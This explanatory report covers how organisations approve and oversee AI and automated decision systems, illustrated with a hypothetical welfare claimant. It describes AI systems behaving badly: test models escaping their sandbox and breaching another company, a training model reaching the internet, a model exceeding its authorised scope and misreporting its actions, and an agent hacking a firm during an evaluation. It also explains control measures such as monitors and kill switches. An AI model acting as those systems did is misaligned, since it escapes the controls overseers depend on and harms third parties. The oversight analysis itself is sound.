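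In the summer of 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke out of their isolated environment and breached another company, Hugging Face. Requiring approval before release could not have stopped them, because they had not reached that stage. OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning (training a model through rewards for its behaviour) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and it put its largest planned run on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) commits the company to requiring, throughout training, stronger evidence of aligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that follows its developers' intentions and responds to human oversight.

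The release gate still mattered in the case of GPT-6.1 Astra. On 28 September OpenAI announced that it would not release the model. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the release had been planned for October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model fell short on staying within its authorised scope and on telling users what it had done, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Jain added that a model that keeps strictly within scope may give up too easily when a task gets difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra had improved at persisting with difficult tasks, so the approvers were weighing that improvement against its shortcomings. Jain's statement did not include the scores that decided the outcome.

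OpenAI gave up fairly little by holding Astra 6.1 back. The previous model, GPT-6 Astra, was less than a month old and remained in use. According to a Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, OpenAI hopes to train the same base model further for later releases. OpenAI's later account, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), likewise describes holding the model back until it meets the company's standards.

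On the day it announced the refusal, OpenAI also proposed a check during training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Unlike Canada's questionnaire, a safety case has no fixed list of questions. For Ana's agency, it might start from the claim that no one loses a payment because of a data error, break this into smaller claims about payroll records and caseworkers' time, and give evidence for each. The approver can then challenge whichever step looks weakest.

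The proposed evidence for a training run is mostly technical. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists measures such as attacking the isolated test environments to find gaps, tracking whether models recognise that they are being tested, and keeping records of their actions that nobody can alter. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers would also review each case, and any one could veto the run. The leaders in charge of the run would be accountable for the safety case and the response to any incident, including in their performance reviews.

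That arrangement has the three elements of accountability in Bovens's definition, but the forum is inside the company. The arrangement also depends on reviewers who can judge the argument. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) identified this as an unsolved problem, along with the lack of reliable methods for assuring the safety of more dangerous future systems. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

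By November OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to use by its own employees, and another before release to customers. These reviews have slowed it down. The company reports "great cost and delays" from securing its research environments, and IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that a further halt in September, after a model in training reached the internet, lasted 11 days. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report on the company's later proposals, describes OpenAI's complaint that it bears such costs and delays without knowing whether its rivals apply comparable standards. OpenAI wants shared rules requiring every developer to show adequate safeguards before its models pass a set capability limit. It has left open who would enforce them, a question that statutes on frontier developers have begun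 to address.

### Approvals that go out of date

An approval covers a system as it was when somebody reviewed it, but the system or its use may later change. Erpenbach's *Board Oversight of AI* describes how a tool's role can change while its paperwork and its entry in the risk register stay the same. A firm adopts a model to summarise documents and later uses it to rank them. A provider's routine update alters the model's behaviour. Or the software stays the same, but staff start deferring to its output until the tool is in effect making the decision. In each case, the people answerable for the system may never have reviewed what it now does.

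Ana's case includes such a change. Suppose the director approved the software at the original threshold of 0.7, with tests and a staffing plan based on that threshold. The operations manager then lowered the threshold to 0.6, and the software flagged Ana at 0.64, which it would not have done at 0.7.

The approval of a system can therefore become outdated, just as the approval of a refund can, but it is much harder to list every fact it depended on. Some of those facts come to light only in use. OpenAI's account of models that work on long tasks describes how incidents during internal use led the company to pause a model. It turned the failures into new tests and found that models that did better on those tests behaved more safely in production. The company concludes that evaluations before deployment are most useful when they resemble the tasks a model will face. This is encouraging for later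 models, but these tests could be written only after the first model had failed.

The approver may also lack important facts when signing. Hill (2026) argues in *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* that doubts and assumptions can disappear as analysis passes from specialists to managers to the executive who authorises a decision, even if everyone does their job competently. In Ana's agency, an engineer's note about duplicate wages might become "minor data issues" in the test report and be left out of the director's two-page briefing. Hill's paper is theoretical and has no data on how often this happens. If this is common, a committee can question the named approver, but that person has little real control.

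### Conditions, expiry dates and triggers

One reply is to approve less at a time. A conditional approval might allow the software in a single office, at a fixed threshold, and require monthly error figures. OpenAI's stages work somewhat like this, since employees use a model before customers do. Amsterdam's live pilot of Smart Check did too, and it exposed a bias that earlier tests had missed, but some of the harm fell on real applicants. Monitoring also costs money. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing used for the model runs it covers.

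Attaching a condition to an approval also requires someone who can withdraw the approval quickly. According to IT之家, OpenAI has built a system that can halt further output from research workloads within 35 seconds of a stop order. A welfare agency that halted its automated screening would need spare caseworkers who still knew how to screen claims by hand.

With an expiry date, a system stops unless somebody makes the case for keeping it, so a critic no longer has to persuade the director to withdraw a working system. The Canadian guidance comes close to this. Departments are to review and approve their assessments on a schedule, more often for Level III and IV systems, but each department chooses its own interval.

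When approvals expire, even systems that haven't changed must be reassessed, which takes a lot of work. If a fresh assessment took four people two weeks, Ana's agency would spend 320 hours on it, slightly more than its caseworkers have in a month for checking flags. Renewals could easily become a formality. Longer intervals between them save work but miss more changes. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI has committed under EU rules to consider at least every six months whether its safety reports on its most capable models need updating. It had planned to release a new version about one month after GPT-6 Astra.

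Re-approval on defined triggers directs review effort to systems that have changed. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* calls for a new impact assessment after "significant modifications", and Erpenbach would have boards treat major model updates, changes of provider and new integrations as possible reasons to reopen approval. For a system like Ana's, this seems the best use of effort among the three options, provided the triggers include changes to the threshold. It is debatable whether lowering the threshold from 0.7 to 0.6 is a significant modification, and the manager who wants the change should not decide.

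A broad list of triggers sends every small correction back to the director, who may start approving them unread, while a narrow one lets important changes through. The agency also needs to know about changes made elsewhere, so its contract must require the supplier to announce updates before installing them.

Gradual changes are the hardest to catch. For example, caseworkers might clear fewer flags each month because every clearance needs a written justification. The software, the contract and the threshold would stay the same, so no event would reopen the approval. The agency could decide to reopen it if the clearance rate falls below a set figure, but it would then have to record clearances from the first day and agree on the figure before release, when it has no experience of the system in use.

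## The argument that design, training and institutions come first

If caseworkers clear fewer flags because a rule requires a written justification for every clearance, the cause is that rule, which somebody else made. On the upstream account, that person should answer for its effects.

Defenders of this account make two claims that need different evidence. The first is that people upstream have already made much of the decision before a reviewer sees the case. The second, the precondition argument, is that their choices determine whether the reviewer can use whatever authority remains. Either claim can be true without the other. A clerk who posts speeding fines at a fixed rate has nothing left to decide, even with plenty of time. A doctor may still have the whole diagnosis to make, but with only four minutes and an unreliable diagnostic program.

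### Decisions made before the case arrives

The claim that people upstream make much of the decision is older than today's machine learning. In *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, Bovens and Zouridis (2002) described large public agencies whose officials had once dealt with individual clients and used wide discretion. In some of these agencies those officials were gone, and system analysts and software designers had become the key actors. Bovens and Zouridis thought computers now applied the law almost perfectly, but they worried about the designers' discretion and about how an agency could still treat people with difficult cases fairly.

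When a claimant's file shows two identical wage entries for March, a caseworker decides whether the claimant has two jobs or an employer who reported the same wages twice by mistake. A programmer who tells the software to add such entries together makes that decision for every claimant. A parliamentary committee could examine the programmer's choice once instead of reading thousands of files, but the programmer never meets the people it affects.

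*Digital discretion*, a review of research on public agencies, likewise concludes that frontline officials' discretion is shrinking. It adds that the effect of digital systems depends partly on policymakers and on how professionalised the frontline staff are, so the claim probably holds better for calculating benefits than for diagnosing patients.

Ji (2026) argues in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* that authority often begins when a system defines what the decision is about. For example, a system may measure need by predicted cost, as one American health-risk algorithm did, or merit by a score. People then choose from the options this definition leaves open. Later remedies usually accept the definition too. A rejected applicant may learn what to change to succeed next time, but that advice doesn't question the target. Ana's appeal likewise got her money back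 without reopening the agency's choice of what to look for.

Ji's argument is philosophical and mostly concerns choices that shape a life, such as a career. Ji does not measure how often a system hides an option that people would have wanted. Somebody has to frame every official decision, and a caseworker with a paper form also inherits a set of options. Software mainly makes the framing harder to see and applies it to more people at once.

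In *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, published in PNAS, Hilbert (2026) turns the claim into a method for assigning responsibility. A person must specify an objective before any machine-learning system can learn, and people make further deliberate choices at each later stage. Hilbert sorts these choices into five layers, which fit Ana's case as follows.

| Layer | What people choose | In Ana's case |
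|---|---|---|
| Objective | What the system should optimise | Leadership picks a stand-in for fraud |
| Training | Data, model design, corrections to behaviour | An engineer leaves duplicate wages in the files |
| Deployment | Setting, users, safeguards | A manager lowers the threshold, which leaves 20 minutes for each flag |
| Use | What to ask of the system and how to act on its output | A caseworker confirms the flag without phoning the employer |
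| Continuing care | Whether to watch for harm and correct it | The agency hears of the error from the tribunal and can repair the data or leave it |

At each layer, Hilbert would ask whether the choice was that party's own intentional conduct, whether it contributed to a foreseeable kind of harm, and how much responsibility the party therefore bears. He compares a language model to a die, whose manufacturer chooses the number of sides, and therefore the odds, but not what anyone rolls. If five identical rolls in a row would injure someone, the manufacturer can expect that to happen occasionally and should warn users or change the design. Hilbert puts the chance at 0.01 percent, which is right for five sixes, but the chance of five identical rolls of any number is about 0.08 percent. Similarly, although the engineer could not have known about Ana, they could have known that duplicate entries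 would inflate somebody's income.

This is a good answer to a company that blames its model, but it helps less in deciding how much blame each person deserves. Hilbert holds people more responsible the more specific their intention was, and only the caseworker specifically intended to stop Ana's payment. He also considers what each party knew or should have known, which is a reason to hold the engineer responsible as well. Two people could apply his method to Ana's case in good faith and divide the blame differently, and Hilbert lists how to divide responsibility among many contributors as a remaining gap in the law.

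### What a reviewer needs

The precondition argument concerns the part of the decision that earlier choices leave open. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) state it most clearly in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. They treat reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight and hold that an overseer is effective if and only if he or she meets four conditions.

Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. Someone whose stop button is broken lacks it, as does someone whose objections the organisation ignores by default. At Ana's agency, the supplier decides whether the screen has a button for clearing a flag, and a manager decides whether a caseworker may press it without a supervisor.

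Epistemic access means having sufficient, though not necessarily perfect, knowledge of the situation, including what could go wrong, which actions are available and what they would do. If the screen shows Ana's total income but not the two payroll entries behind it, the interface designer has hidden the one fact that could have made the caseworker suspicious. Whoever sets the staffing level decides whether the caseworker has time to look for it elsewhere.

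Self-control means the person can choose any available action and carry it out. Exhaustion and boredom undermine it. Sterz and colleagues give the example of supervising a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so uneventful that an ordinary person cannot help losing concentration. The people who design the job and the shifts have the most influence over how tired or bored the supervisor gets.

The last condition, fitting intentions, is that the person wants to reduce the risks. It can fail because of prejudice, laziness or conflicting tasks. A recruiter who must prevent unfair rejections and also invite only the highest-scoring candidates will sometimes have to neglect one task. Ana's caseworker is in a similar position if managers judge caseworkers by the overpayments they find. People upstream have the least control over this condition. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*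 (2025) accepts that designers may be unable to stop someone with bad intentions, though it says satisfying work should make good intentions more likely.

Sterz and colleagues also argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible. If they are right, an agency that denies reviewers information both weakens its oversight and loses its grounds for blaming them. But a caseworker who knows that the file has too little information to support a decision, and signs anyway, may not be responsible for missing the duplicate wages but is still responsible for signing.

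People in this position may also feel less responsible. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports a study of human oversight in which a drone crashed. Participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to the crash than those who had one. These feelings do not establish how responsible the participants were, but they suggest that an organisation cannot keep reviewers conscientious merely by telling them the decision is theirs.

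Requiring reviewers to explain their decisions can help or harm, according to Sterz and colleagues. Reviewers who expect questions may pay closer attention, but if they have to file a report only when they override the system, they may leave its errors uncorrected. Ana's agency could ask for reasons in a random sample of both cleared and confirmed flags. This would take some time but would no longer favour the software's answer.

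### The choices behind each condition

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) turn these conditions into a framework that an organisation can fill in for its own system. They divide oversight into monitoring, which depends mainly on knowledge and has three preconditions, and intervention, which depends mainly on causal power and has two. The table's last column shows how these preconditions apply to Ana's agency.

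| Precondition | What the reviewer needs | Upstream choice that sets it |
|---|---|---|
| Information availability | Relevant signs that arrive in time | Whether the supplier displays separate payroll entries |
| Information detection | A fair chance of noticing them | Screen layout, alerts and minutes per case |
| Information interpretation | The ability to judge what they mean | Training, written standards and news of how past cases turned out |
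| Oversight capability | Authority, skill, willingness and coordination with colleagues | Permissions, recruitment, targets and the division of duties |
| Intervention feasibility | An action that works and does not cost too much | The delay before payment stops and the effort needed to clear a flag |

A failure in any row can make the others useless. For example, the agency could make both payroll entries available to the caseworker but stop the payment before anyone opened the file.

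However, "determine" slightly overstates the relation between the two columns. A persistent caseworker can phone the employer from a corridor, let the backlog grow or refuse to sign, and people do rescue badly designed systems this way. But an agency that relies on this has made correct decisions depend on employees who are willing to miss their targets. The precondition argument therefore still holds as a claim about what reviewers can ordinarily do.

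Gaube and colleagues also separate oversight of single outputs from two slower kinds. In the systemic layer, developers or managers look for patterns across many cases and may retrain the model or reorganise the work. In the compliance layer, someone enforces legal and contractual duties. A reviewer who cannot remove a risk can report it to one of these layers. After discovering the duplicate wages, Ana's caseworker could have cleared her flag and sent a note to someone who could correct the payroll feed. The agency would have to set up that route beforehand and assign someone to read the notes.

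The framework grew out of a 2025 research seminar. Gaube and colleagues tried their template on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. Filling it in revealed dependencies and risks that people might have overlooked, but the researchers did not measure whether the resulting arrangements prevented more harm.

### Sixty-three seconds a case

Staffing decisions limit how long a reviewer can spend on each case. If a bank has five people check 2,000 loan decisions a day, and each works for seven hours, they have 35 hours in total, or 63 seconds a case.

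This assumes that nobody takes a break, attends a meeting or waits for a file to open, and that one person checks each case. Reviewers can spend their time unevenly. If they gave every file 30 seconds, they would have time left for 110 ten-minute phone calls, or one for roughly every 18 cases, but they would have to choose the right cases to call about after half a minute's reading. The bank would need 48 reviewers to allow ten minutes for every case.

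A manager, unlike a reviewer, could hire the other 43 reviewers or send fewer cases for review, though reviewing fewer cases would let some errors reach customers unchecked. Training might help the five reviewers use their 63 seconds better, but it would not give them time to phone each applicant's employer about wages.

### Preventing errors or catching them

Time is one of several places where review can fail. Suppose the bank's software makes 300 errors a day, and 80 percent of them are among the 2,000 cases that reach a reviewer. The reviewers notice 50 percent of the errors they see, act on 70 percent of those they notice, and stop 90 percent of those they act on before the decision takes effect. The share of all errors that they prevent is

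$$0.8 \times 0.5 \times 0.7 \times 0.9 = 0.252$$

or 25.2 percent. About 76 errors are prevented and 224 take effect. None of the four rates looks disastrous alone, and the overall result is poor because errors escape at every step.

The bank might improve the software or help its reviewers to notice more.

| Change | Errors made | Share prevented | Errors that take effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 25.2% | 224 |
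| Reviewers notice 75% of the errors they see | 300 | 37.8% | 187 |
| Reviewers notice every error they see | 300 | 50.4% | 149 |
| Engineers halve the errors | 150 | 25.2% | 112 |
| Engineers halve the errors and reviewers notice all they see | 150 | 50.4% | 74 |

Preventing half the errors at source does more good than having reviewers notice every error they see, because those reviewers would still never see a fifth of the errors and would fail to stop some of the ones they noticed.

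The ranking depends on the numbers. Let *n* be the share of errors that reviewers notice, and let *c* be the product of the other three rates, here 0.504. Halving the errors leaves half of 1 − *cn*, while perfect noticing leaves 1 − *c*. Halving is therefore better when

$$c < \frac{1}{2-n}$$

With *n* at 0.5, perfect noticing leaves fewer errors than halving the number of errors made if *c* is above two-thirds. If 95 percent of errors reached a reviewer, and reviewers acted on 90 percent of those they noticed and stopped 95 percent of these in time, *c* would be 0.81. Perfect noticing would then leave 56 errors, and halving would leave 89. So a bank whose review process works well apart from the noticing should spend its money on improving noticing. Even at the earlier, lower value of *c*, perfect noticing is better if engineers remove less than about 34 percent of the errors. Removing a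 quarter, for example, would leave 168.

The calculation is also based on the assumption that the errors the engineers remove are typical. If they removed all the errors that reviewers would have caught anyway, along with some others, the remaining 150 would all take effect, slightly more than the 149 that would if reviewers noticed every error. Reviewers might also grow careless as errors became rarer, but even if the share they noticed fell from 50 to 20 percent, 135 errors would take effect, still fewer than 149.

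The comparison counts every error equally, although a wrongly refused mortgage matters more than a misspelt name. It also omits the cost of each improvement and the mistakes that reviewers introduce. If reviewers wrongly reversed 2 percent of the 1,760 correct decisions they see, they would add about 35 errors a day.

Hilbert warns against simply multiplying the probabilities for a system's layers as if they were independent, because each layer shapes others. This objection applies to the comparisons, which change one rate and hold the others constant, but not to the 25.2 percent figure, because each rate behind it counts only the errors that survived the previous step. If every error were noticed, the bank's five reviewers would have 240 a day to deal with. At ten minutes each, that would take 40 hours, and the reviewers have 35 between them, so the 70 and 90 percent rates would almost certainly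 fall.

How well review works also depends on people upstream. To raise the noticing rate, the bank would have to change its screens, training or staffing, and reviewers control none of these. Whoever decides which cases to send for review sets the first rate, and a manager's targets affect how often a reviewer acts on a doubt. The engineers can delay the decision by an hour to give reviewers longer to stop it. The calculation therefore supports the precondition argument under either ranking, but it supports putting money into the software rather than into review only when the numbers fall on one side of the boundary.

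### Making institutions prove that oversight works

A law that requires a human reviewer may not address any of these rates. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 documents from around the world to see what they required of people at the moment an algorithm produces a prediction. The documents were 23 proposed or enacted laws, eight pieces of official guidance and ten documents about contested American risk-scoring tools.

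Twenty of them restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means. An agency can avoid such a restriction by having somebody click "approve". Another 14, including Canada's directive, emphasise that a person must keep discretion or make the final decision. The remaining seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". None of the seven defines the word precisely, though together they suggest that reviewers should be able to disagree with the system, understand it and weigh all the relevant information.

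Green found that few policymakers who required human oversight cited evidence that people can provide it, and he concluded from the research then available that people usually cannot. He also argues that these policies do harm because a human reviewer makes a poor system look safe enough to adopt. When the system fails, the operator can be blamed rather than the leaders who bought it.

Green's discussion of *State v. Loomis* shows how confused the purpose of review can become. The Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a tool that estimates a defendant's risk of being arrested again, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green argues that if the score may never change a sentence, courts have no reason to use it, and if it is supposed to improve sentences, it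 must change some. A judge who is told that the score should improve sentences but never change them cannot tell what successful oversight would look like.

Green proposes a two-stage process for agencies that want to use an algorithm. An agency would first have to justify in writing why an algorithm is suitable for the decision, and give evidence that the proposed human oversight works. If the evidence is lacking, the agency should not use the algorithm for that decision. The agency would then publish its justification, and could not adopt the system without democratic review and approval. Under this process, Amsterdam's elected council would have decided whether to approve Smart Check before the pilot began.

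The proposal is attractive mainly because it shifts the burden of proof. Before any customer had to show that the bank's reviewers found too few errors, the bank would have to plant some known errors among the 2,000 cases and report how many the reviewers found at 63 seconds a case. In form, though, this is another release approval, and it can go out of date if the caseload grows. Reviewers may also check more carefully than usual during a trial because they know they are being watched.

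### When the conditions are met and the decision is still wrong

Reviewers need time and information to review a decision well, but having them does not guarantee a good review. If Ana's caseworker had an hour, both payroll entries and the employer's telephone number, he or she might still confirm the flag out of carelessness or dislike. Most of the blame would then belong to the caseworker, because the agency would have done its part. The precondition argument can be a reason to excuse a reviewer who lacked the means to act, but it does not show that the people who supply those means should answer for everything reviewers do with them.

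This argument can also push responsibility back indefinitely, because everyone's authority depends on something that somebody else provided. The operations manager can say that the finance ministry sets the budget, and the ministry can say that parliament does. It makes sense to stop at the people who had usable authority over the condition that failed. If the caseworker needed a second payroll field on the screen, and the manager could have ordered it for a few hundred euros, the ministry's budget does not excuse the manager. The definition of responsibility that Sterz and colleagues use allows for this, because it lets a deployer and a reviewer both be responsible for the same risk.

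Another objection is that designers cannot foresee every case. The philosopher Andreas Matthias made an influential version of this objection in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). He argued that people are normally responsible for a machine's behaviour because they can predict and control it. When a machine learns from experience and changes its own behaviour, neither its maker nor its operator can still predict what it will do. Matthias concluded that it would then be unjust to hold either of them responsible, and that nobody else could be held responsible instead.

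Hilbert answers that responsibility requires only a foreseeable category of harm, not a foreseeable event. He cites the AI agent that broke into another company during a security evaluation. Nobody at the developer chose its roughly 17,600 recorded actions, but people had deliberately switched off safety filters and given it a test to score well on. His answer seems right for that case, but it gets weaker as the category gets broader. Everybody can foresee that software will sometimes make mistakes, and if that were enough, every designer would be responsible for every error. An engineer can act on a more specific prediction, such as that duplicate payroll entries will double some people's incomes.

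Even the vaguer prediction that some errors will surprise them gives designers a reason to leave someone able to catch those errors. The limits of foresight therefore support giving someone authority at the moment of decision, and the precondition argument shows who has to provide it.

### Many hands

The last difficulty for the upstream account is that many people work upstream. In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum explained why the problem of many hands, which Bovens also discusses, is so common with computers. People usually blame someone who both caused a harm and was at fault, through intent or carelessness. In a large organisation, the person who caused the harm may not be the person who was at fault.

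At Ana's agency, the engineer knew about the duplicate wages but expected a person to check each flag. The manager lowered the threshold without knowing that the data were faulty. The director did not know either fact in detail, and the caseworker who stopped the payment saw only one income figure. Each has a partial excuse, and together the excuses may leave Ana with nobody to blame, although ordinary care by any one of them could have prevented the harm. Moving accountability to earlier stages can make this worse, because it replaces one identifiable caseworker with a dozen people in two organisations.

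In *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Buddeberg (2026) distinguishes three kinds of responsibility: authorship of an action and liability for it, a duty of care for a task, and an obligation to justify one's conduct. She observes that discussion of AI has concentrated on the first. The problem of many hands is worst there, because someone has to divide the blame after the event. Duties of care are easier to share. An agency can tell the engineer to report faulty data and the manager to ask about them, and each can fail in that duty regardless of what the other does.

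Writers on meaningful human control have a more demanding reply. The phrase became popular in debates about autonomous weapons, and Green notes that there is no consensus on what it requires. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). One, tracking, requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts. Software that stops Ana's payment over a payroll error fails this condition, because the agency's reason for stopping payments is that people have earned too much.

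The tracing condition addresses the problem of many hands. It requires that the outcome be traceable to at least one person, involved in the system's design or use, who understands what the system can do and that others may legitimately hold him or her responsible for its effects. That person need not be the one closest to the decision.

The tracing condition differs from the tracing that Hilbert recommends because it can fail. His method follows a harmful output back to past intentions, and it always finds some because somebody chose the objective. Under the tracing condition, if the engineer understands the data and the manager understands the workload but nobody understands how the two interact, the system isn't under meaningful human control, however many deliberate choices went into it. An agency can discover this before release and must then inform someone, simplify the system or not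 use it. Any responsibility gap that remains is a defect the agency should have repaired, and its leaders can answer for leaving it open.

That seems the best reply available, but it requires a lot of one person. For a large model with several suppliers, perhaps nobody can understand the training data, the contract and the caseworkers' routine well enough. An organisation may then appoint someone who signs the form but understands none of them, which meets the condition only formally. The person also needs the power to act on what they understand. If the director of Ana's agency reads the engineer's note but cannot suspend the software without the ministry's permission, tracing leads to someone who was informed but could do little.

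Appointing more overseers does not always help. Gaube and colleagues completed their template for a hiring system with two formally designated overseers. Writing down the roles and decision thresholds showed them that responsibility could diffuse between the two, and they concluded that the overseers needed more clearly defined roles and stronger accountability.

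## Experiments on people who review automated decisions

The calculation for the bank assumed, without any measurement, that reviewers notice half of the errors they see. An experiment can measure that share, and researchers can also change one condition, such as what appears on the reviewer's screen, while keeping the others fixed.

### Hiring and lending on biased advice

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report an experiment that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran in 2023 with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. To create a pool of applicants whose real performance they knew, the researchers first had 528 members of the public do timed sums and play a game in which a borrower decides how much money to return to a lender. They then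 trained models to predict who would do well. The "fair" models used age, education, income and an interview score. The "generic" models also used gender and nationality, and favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat.

Each professional made twelve choices between pairs of applicants. Their pay depended on how one of the applicants they chose had performed. 460 participants worked alone, 474 saw grades from a fair model and 477 saw grades from a generic one. The researchers told those who saw the generic model's grades that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate.

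Despite this warning, participants followed the discriminatory system as often as the fair one. Those who worked alone favoured women and Germans. Those who used the fair system no longer favoured women but still favoured Germans. Those who used the discriminatory system discriminated against women and Italians.

These people were not deferring to the machine, however. When one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, participants chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, a tendency to discount a machine's advice, and report no automation bias. Most participants would have earned more by following either system every time. The discriminatory advice only weakly affected each choice, but that was enough to change which groups lost out. This supports the conclusion of the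 Commission's own summary, EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), that human oversight alone is insufficient to prevent discrimination.

The reason the oversight failed is less clear. Participants could overrule the system and knew it was biased, so they had two of the things that Sterz and colleagues say an overseer needs. They had little reason to use either, because the payment rewarded performance and the generic models predicted performance better (about 91 percent accuracy against 85 in the researchers' checks). In interviews with 13 participants, people put their company's interests before their own view of fairness and asked for better guidance on when to override. The researchers paid nobody for being fair, so the experiment cannot show whether a different incentive would have helped. Participants also questioned the researchers'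 choice of characteristics to show and the way the system presented its advice.

### One dangerous command among many safe ones

Claude Code, a programming agent, used to ask users by default to approve individual actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that an automated check would review actions instead for new sessions on several subscription plans, and described a study supporting the change.

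A research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to work on code in an environment set up for the study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage, since only the displayed text had changed. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the vendor was measuring.

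Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, stopped the command. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. Testers stopped about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent of those after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed level. If the bank's reviewers stopped errors at the testers' average rate, they would prevent about 33 of the day's 300 errors, rather than the 76 calculated earlier.

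Anthropic also reports how the two sets of results overlapped, which indicates how much a person would add as a second line of defence behind the software. Testers stopped six of the 116 commands that the check missed, about 5 percent, so adding a tester to the check would have raised the number of commands stopped from 937 to 943. A person who saw only the few commands that the software flagged as doubtful might examine them more closely, but the study did not test that arrangement.

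Anthropic sells the product, and fewer interruptions make it more useful to customers. The testers were not working on their own projects, so a careless approval had no consequences for them. A developer whose own database was at risk might read more closely. Anthropic does not say how many harmless commands the check would have blocked in the study, and software that refused every command would have scored 100 percent. It also does not say how the vendor decided when to show the dangerous prompt. If testers who clicked quickly got through more prompts, part of the fall from 17 to 5 percent reflects differences between testers rather than fatigue. Even so, 13.6 percent is a very low rate for commands that were meant to be obviously dangerous. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

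In the company's usage records, which come from people doing real work, users refuse 3 percent of permission prompts. That rate could be right, since most commands are harmless, but the experiment gives reason to doubt it. However, users reject 39 percent of the plans that the agent presents for approval.

No one has shown why users reject plans more often than commands. A plan may get more attention because it arrives less often or is easier to read. Users also know what they wanted the agent to do, so they may be rejecting plans that are safe but unhelpful. If attention explains the difference, organisations should have people review plans and software review single actions. But if users are mostly rejecting unhelpful plans, the 39 percent figure is weak evidence of whether they would catch a dangerous one. Anthropic could test this by planting a dangerous step in some plans, as it did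 with commands.

Many users have also given up some of the authority the prompts gave them. According to the same records, 62 percent have at some point told the agent to stop asking for approval to run shell commands, which can change or delete files, or have bypassed permission checks altogether. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks bypassed.

Anthropic also compared manually approved sessions with automatically checked ones, among those its safety monitoring had flagged between May and June 2026. A model classified 6.3 percent of the manually approved sessions as containing a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of the automatically checked ones. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users were not randomly assigned to a mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

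### Whether a person improves on the machine

Anthropic's study compared people with software, but most organisations have the software advise and a person decide. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) collects 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports the differences in standard deviations, as Hedges' *g*, where 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

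The combinations did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the better of the person or the tool working alone (*g* = −0.23). The first figure is relevant to an agency deciding whether to give its caseworkers a tool, and the second to an agency that already has an accurate tool and wants to know whether adding a reviewer would make its decisions more accurate. The losses came in tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options, as most reviewers do.

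The results depended heavily on whether the person or the AI was better at the task. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were 55 percent accurate, the AI 73 percent, and the two together 69 percent. In another on identifying birds, people were 81 percent accurate, the AI 73 percent, and the two together 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. If so, a reviewer adds most to decisions where the machine is weaker, and an organisation is unlikely to have automated those first.

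The same team repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 420 papers and 1,955 measured effects. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.35). Only 171 of the effects allow the second comparison. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage of the automated process, so individual figures may contain errors, but both findings agree with those of the earlier analysis, which used an almost entirely different set of studies.

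Averages like these can hide whether reviewers catch the machine's mistakes, which is what they are there to do. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which a model had low confidence, of which the model had answered 46 correctly and 76 incorrectly. It reports that showing people the model's top answers made them much more accurate where the model was right but gave no meaningful gain where it was wrong, which is where a second opinion was most valuable.

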